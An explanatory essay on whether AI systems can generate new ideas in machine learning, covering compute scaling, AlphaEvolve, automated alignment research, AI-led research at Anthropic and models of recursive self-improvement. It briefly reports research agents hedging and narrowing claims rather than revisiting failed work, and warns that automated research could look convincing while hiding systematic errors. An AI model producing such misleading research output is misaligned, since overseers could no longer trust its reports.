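Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that from 2014 to 2023, the computation used in training grew about a million-fold, while efficiency improved 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computation accounts for 58% of the combined gain. They attribute 60% to 95% of the reduction in models' errors to computation.

Better data explains some of what remains. Epoch AI notes that tenfold gains each year would make DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, from 2019, although their designs are not that different. It suggests that better data may explain most of the gap. For example, a small model can learn from a larger model's outputs. An early model trained this way kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation.

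Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with different combinations of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newest text raised efficiency 12-fold, and the newest recipe raised it 3.7-fold. Together they raised it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

This doesn't mean that ideas contributed little. The oldest recipe in the comparison was GPT-2's, which already used a Transformer, so the experiment left out the switch to Transformers, the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also argue that better recipes mattered mainly because they allowed larger models to be trained without the process breaking down, a benefit that measuring efficiency in a small model can't detect. Improving the data takes ideas too. The newest collection used a program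 trained to predict which pages would improve a model, a clever use of familiar tools.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thinks researchers overrate their own insights. He argues that building in knowledge of a problem helps for a while, but a simpler method does better as computation gets cheaper. He calls the lesson bitter because the method that succeeds is rarely the one researchers hoped for.

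Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In the 1970s, statistical speech recognisers beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced early programs that looked for features researchers had chosen. Sutton recommends search and learning, the two methods he thinks can keep improving with more computation.

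One reply to Sutton is that someone had to invent the methods that make good use of computation. His account leaves room for this, since he writes that progress came when computation became available and people found a way to use it. He objects to building in knowledge of chess or speech, not to insight about learning. The Transformer fits his lesson well because its inventors removed an assumption about how to process a sentence, but they could do so only because they understood the drawbacks of recurrence. Convolutional networks fit less well because they build in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image, which Sutton lists among the few ideas that survived.

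The figures from Gundlach and colleagues give a rough idea of how much one such insight helped. Someone who had kept using LSTMs would have needed at least 352 times as much computation to match an early Transformer trained on a 2023 budget. Training budgets for notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so reaching that much computation would have taken at least four years. The real delay would probably have been much longer, because the estimate counts only the number of calculations, and an LSTM has to do many of them one after another. This weakens the objection a supporter of Sutton could make, that four years is not long in the history of a science.

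## Can AI supply the ideas that advance machine learning?

People came up with all of the major advances behind today's AI systems, but AI now does a growing share of the work to improve those systems. It does best when a person has already decided what counts as an improvement and a program can measure it. When people provide less of this guidance, the AI's own ideas have to be newer, and its results so far have been weaker.

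### Making existing code faster

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

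Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic doesn't list the changes it made, but programmers usually get such speedups by merging several steps into one, moving less data in and out of memory, or using less precise numbers where precision doesn't matter. None of these is a new idea about how machines learn. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so a 52-fold speedup here doesn't imply the same speedup in real training runs. Comparing models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

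### Searching within a set form

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change a program's method as well as its speed. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each new version. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a program from a stored collection, favouring high scores but keeping some variety.
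2. Show it to a language model, together with other good programs and their scores, and ask for a change.
3. Run the new version and score it.
4. Store it if it is promising, so that later rounds can build on it.

A model can find an advance piece by piece, as a mathematician proves lemmas on the way to a theorem. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. It also made one component of the training code for DeepMind's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by about 1%. Gemini models proposed these changes, making this an early case of a model helping to train its successor, although the gain was small.

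DeepMind researchers went further in a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, by having a machine find the rule that an agent learns by. In the rules that people have written, the agent usually learns to predict its future reward:

*V* = expected value of *r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

The *r* terms are the rewards the agent will receive at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The agent then favours actions that turn out better than it predicted.

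In DeepMind's system, the agent also produces predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, uses what happened to set targets for the agent's actions and these predictions. Many agents learn in different games by following the targets. A program then calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts the meta-network to increase them. After training on 57 Atari games, the resulting learning rule outperformed the best human-designed rules on those games, and it also did well on games not used in its training. The researchers found that some of the unlabelled predictions changed shortly before important events, such as a reward.

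People still chose the meta-network's design, the kinds of output an agent could produce, and the goal of earning more reward. Within those limits, the search determined what an agent should learn to predict, a choice researchers had previously made themselves.

### Why faster matrix multiplication isn't faster yet

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), so a better method could help almost every model. The usual method needs about *n*³ multiplications for two *n* by *n* matrices. Mathematicians have long tried to lower the exponent, and one of OpenAI's October papers claims that it is at most 2.25, down from the previous record of about 2.37. thezvi quotes a commentator who says nobody has yet found a case where the new result makes the calculation faster in practice.

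An exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices and leaves out any constant multiplier. Suppose the new method takes *C* × *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps. It beats the usual method only if

*n*<sup>0.75</sup> > *C*

For a matrix 10,000 numbers wide, a realistic size for a large model, *C* would have to be below 1,000. If *C* were a million, the matrix would have to be more than 100 million numbers wide. These values of *C* are only illustrations, but earlier methods with record exponents had constants so large that nobody used them. Chip designers have also built circuits around the usual method, and a method with fewer multiplications can lose its advantage by moving more data.

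Someone may later find a version with a small constant, but for now the result is more useful for understanding what is possible than for training models.

### Research with a fixed score

Writing a training method from scratch gives an AI system more freedom than editing a program. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could write methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of the literature, proposed methods, and used each one to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see each other's results and work for up to 48 hours.

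The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes half the gap on each of two benchmarks scores 0.5, while one that closes 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other scores 0.3. A separate program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

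The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on benchmarks the agents had not seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

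The agents' ideas were mostly familiar. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an intervention published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used another standard technique, training the model to prefer one answer over another. The variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly during the runs, while the scores rose.

Chen and colleagues made the agents more original by accepting only methods that an AI judge considered novel. For sycophancy, this raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In open-ended tests of the trained models' behaviour, the more novel method did worse on sycophancy, but a more novel method for power seeking did much better. The agents' conservatism is therefore partly a default that researchers can change, as with the fashionable combinations in *The Alien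 Space of Science*, but more novel methods didn't reliably perform better.

All of this depends on good benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people struggle to judge. Automated researchers could then produce work that looks convincing but contains systematic errors nobody notices. New concepts would pose the same problem, because they often arrive before anyone knows how to measure their value.

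### Research without a fixed score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on more open research, using the questions behind two unpublished papers. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments to answer each question in a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

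The reviewers rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They rated originality somewhat higher, at 3 and 2 out of 4, but thought the work relied mainly on earlier research. The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed broken computing environments, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected to stop them.

The agents' first ideas were good too. The original authors found them reasonable, interesting, and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when those ideas produced weak results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. AI reviewers told both agents about many of the problems the human experts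 later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents found that something was wrong but did not use this information to restate the problem, which is a different weakness from a shortage of ideas.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failures, which makes it less likely that a single model or program caused them. The agents had no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the negative paper. Both models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the study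 is better evidence of what agents found difficult in mid-2026 than of a permanent limit.

Anthropic has some evidence that models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed other models only the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice could be improved. At 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is a sign of progress, but it doesn't mean that the model has better research judgement than the researchers.

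### Has AI introduced a new concept in machine learning?

None of these cases is a clear conceptual breakthrough. Faster code trains the same kind of model, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study mostly adapted published methods. The matrix result could contain a new mathematical idea, but a lower exponent alone doesn't establish that.

DeepMind's learning rule comes closest to supplying a new idea because the agents' predictions had no meaning until the search gave them one. People took decades to develop the concept of a value function, the prediction of future reward, which let them ask new questions about learning. One of the machine's predictions would meet the same standard if researchers could work out what it represents and then use it to design other systems. So far, others can reuse the rule only as a finished component, and the more general idea of letting a machine decide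 what to predict came from people.

A company can improve its next machine learning model with a better rule without knowing why the rule is better. But an idea is easier to apply to other problems when a person or an AI system can state the concept behind it. People couldn't have applied residual connections to so many different designs if all they had was one network that happened to work.

### How much AI research does AI lead?

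In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and in August more than 90% of the work was at this level or higher. At AL4, the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

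The difference between AL4 and AL5 matters most for the question of where ideas come from. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as a system that identifies a problem itself, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution. Anthropic found no area of its research at that level. The 26% therefore measures who carries out the work, and a task can count towards it even when a person had the idea. Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate the work.

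A large share of the work also doesn't imply an equally large gain in speed. If AI instantly finished a quarter of a project and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only 1.33 times faster. But Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic suspects the true figure is lower. Yet in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company did not find a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

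In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and his colleagues estimate whether AI's contribution is enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power. They measure ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which a one-point gain takes about 15% more efficiency. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 15% more effort brings about 15% more efficiency. Progress can then sustain itself only if each extra point makes researchers at least 15% more productive, because otherwise the next point takes longer to reach than the last.

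They estimate the actual gain at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. If the improvement since then made engineers four times as productive, the average gain per point is

4<sup>1/16</sup> − 1 ≈ 9%

The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's staff and is probably too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Their estimate is compatible with AI already making research faster, but it suggests that, up to mid-2026, the acceleration still needed more researchers and computing power.

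They also expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others. Measuring whether a program runs faster takes little compute, while testing a new architecture may require a large training run. AI could therefore cause a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts it can improve no longer limit progress.

### Does further progress need new concepts?

Yann LeCun, whose early neural network read postcodes, says that LLMs are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out much of what people learn from the physical world, and estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large model gets from text. He also thinks that predicting one word after another is a poor way to plan. He proposes a system that learns an abstract model of the world, uses it to predict the consequences of possible actions, and picks a plan. He left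 Meta to found a company that works on this approach.

The comparison with a child's eyes is weaker than it seems, because most of what the eye takes in each second repeats what it took in the second before, and people blind from birth still develop ordinary human intelligence. But children learn from far less language than current models need, which suggests that there is a more efficient way to learn.

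LeCun has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the model can't recover from a mistake, it completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. This argument is much weaker now that agents can often notice and fix their mistakes. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 12 hours.

Anthropic argues that big ideas in AI research, such as the Transformer, arrive years apart, and that most progress between them is incremental and comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks, and fixing it. Its model Claude is already good at this kind of work. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* gives the argument some support, since it ranks computation above researchers' insights.

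How reassuring this is depends on how much the big ideas contributed. Estimates of the Transformer's share of past efficiency gains range from about a fifth to almost three quarters. Small improvements to the Transformer were possible only because someone had already invented it, so a long run of them doesn't show that they can continue indefinitely. Anthropic says progress might stall until someone finds a replacement for the Transformer, but considers this unlikely.

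It's also possible that new concepts are necessary and that AI will find them. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining jokes, an ability that models lacked and then acquired. Cunningham and colleagues think research agents may remain worse at major breakthroughs than at measurable improvements, but they also describe how pursuing measurable improvements could lead to a breakthrough. An agent trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from much less data, which would help with many other things. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a modest precedent, since a narrowly stated problem led to an unexpected method. The two case studies suggest otherwise, since their agents became less ambitious when their first ideas failed.

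Both sides could be right about different goals. LeCun's claim is about human-level intelligence, while AI companies could automate much of their research with systems that fall short of it. If those systems found what LeCun thinks is missing, LLMs would have helped produce human-level intelligence. Anthropic sells LLMs and LeCun's company is building an alternative, so neither is neutral.

### A simple model of the speed-up

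The two sides agree that AI can speed up some of the work, so it helps to ask how much the remaining work would hold things back. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this. If a share *w* of the time goes on waiting for new ideas, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Suppose an advance would have taken ten years, with five spent waiting for ideas, and AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster. The other five years shrink to six months, so the advance takes 5.5 years and progress is 1.8 times faster. If only two of the ten years are spent waiting for ideas, the advance takes 2.8 years and progress is 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the rest of the work instantly, progress would be only 2 times faster in the first case and 5 times faster in the second.

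This model makes several assumptions:

- Each idea has to arrive before the work that depends on it can start.
- Ideas keep coming at the human pace, however fast the other work goes.
- The other work really does become ten times faster, and has enough computing power to do so.
- Each advance needs as much work as the last one did.

The assumption about order matters a lot. If half of progress came from new concepts and half from small improvements, and neither had to wait for the other, making the small improvements ten times faster would make overall progress 5.5 times faster instead of 1.8 times. Cunningham and colleagues describe why this might not last. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half of the computation, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. Total computation falls to 55% of what it was, again a 1.8-fold gain, and further work on the improved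 part can save very little.

The assumption that each improvement takes equal effort may be too optimistic, because researchers in many industries have had to work harder for each new one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate in calendar time if more contributors work in parallel and share what they learn. AI agents can do both if there are enough chips for their experiments.

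The pace of ideas is the most uncertain part, because some ideas come from experiments. Suppose half of the waiting time is spent getting experimental results, and AI also makes that half ten times faster. In the first example, the five years of waiting become 2.5 years of human thought and three months of experiments. With six months for everything else, the advance takes 3.25 years, 3.1 times faster than before.

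| Share of time spent waiting for ideas | Experiments don't bring ideas sooner | Half of the wait is for experiments | All of the wait is for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 times faster | 3.1 times faster | 10 times faster |
| A fifth | 3.6 times faster | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |

If AI also came up with the ideas, the thinking involved in research would take less time too, and the pace of human thought would no longer limit progress.

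Researchers introduced residual connections soon after experiments exposed the problem that these connections solve, so faster experiments would probably have brought the idea sooner. Einstein, by contrast, kept his 1913 theory for two years after his own calculation of Mercury's orbit counted against it.
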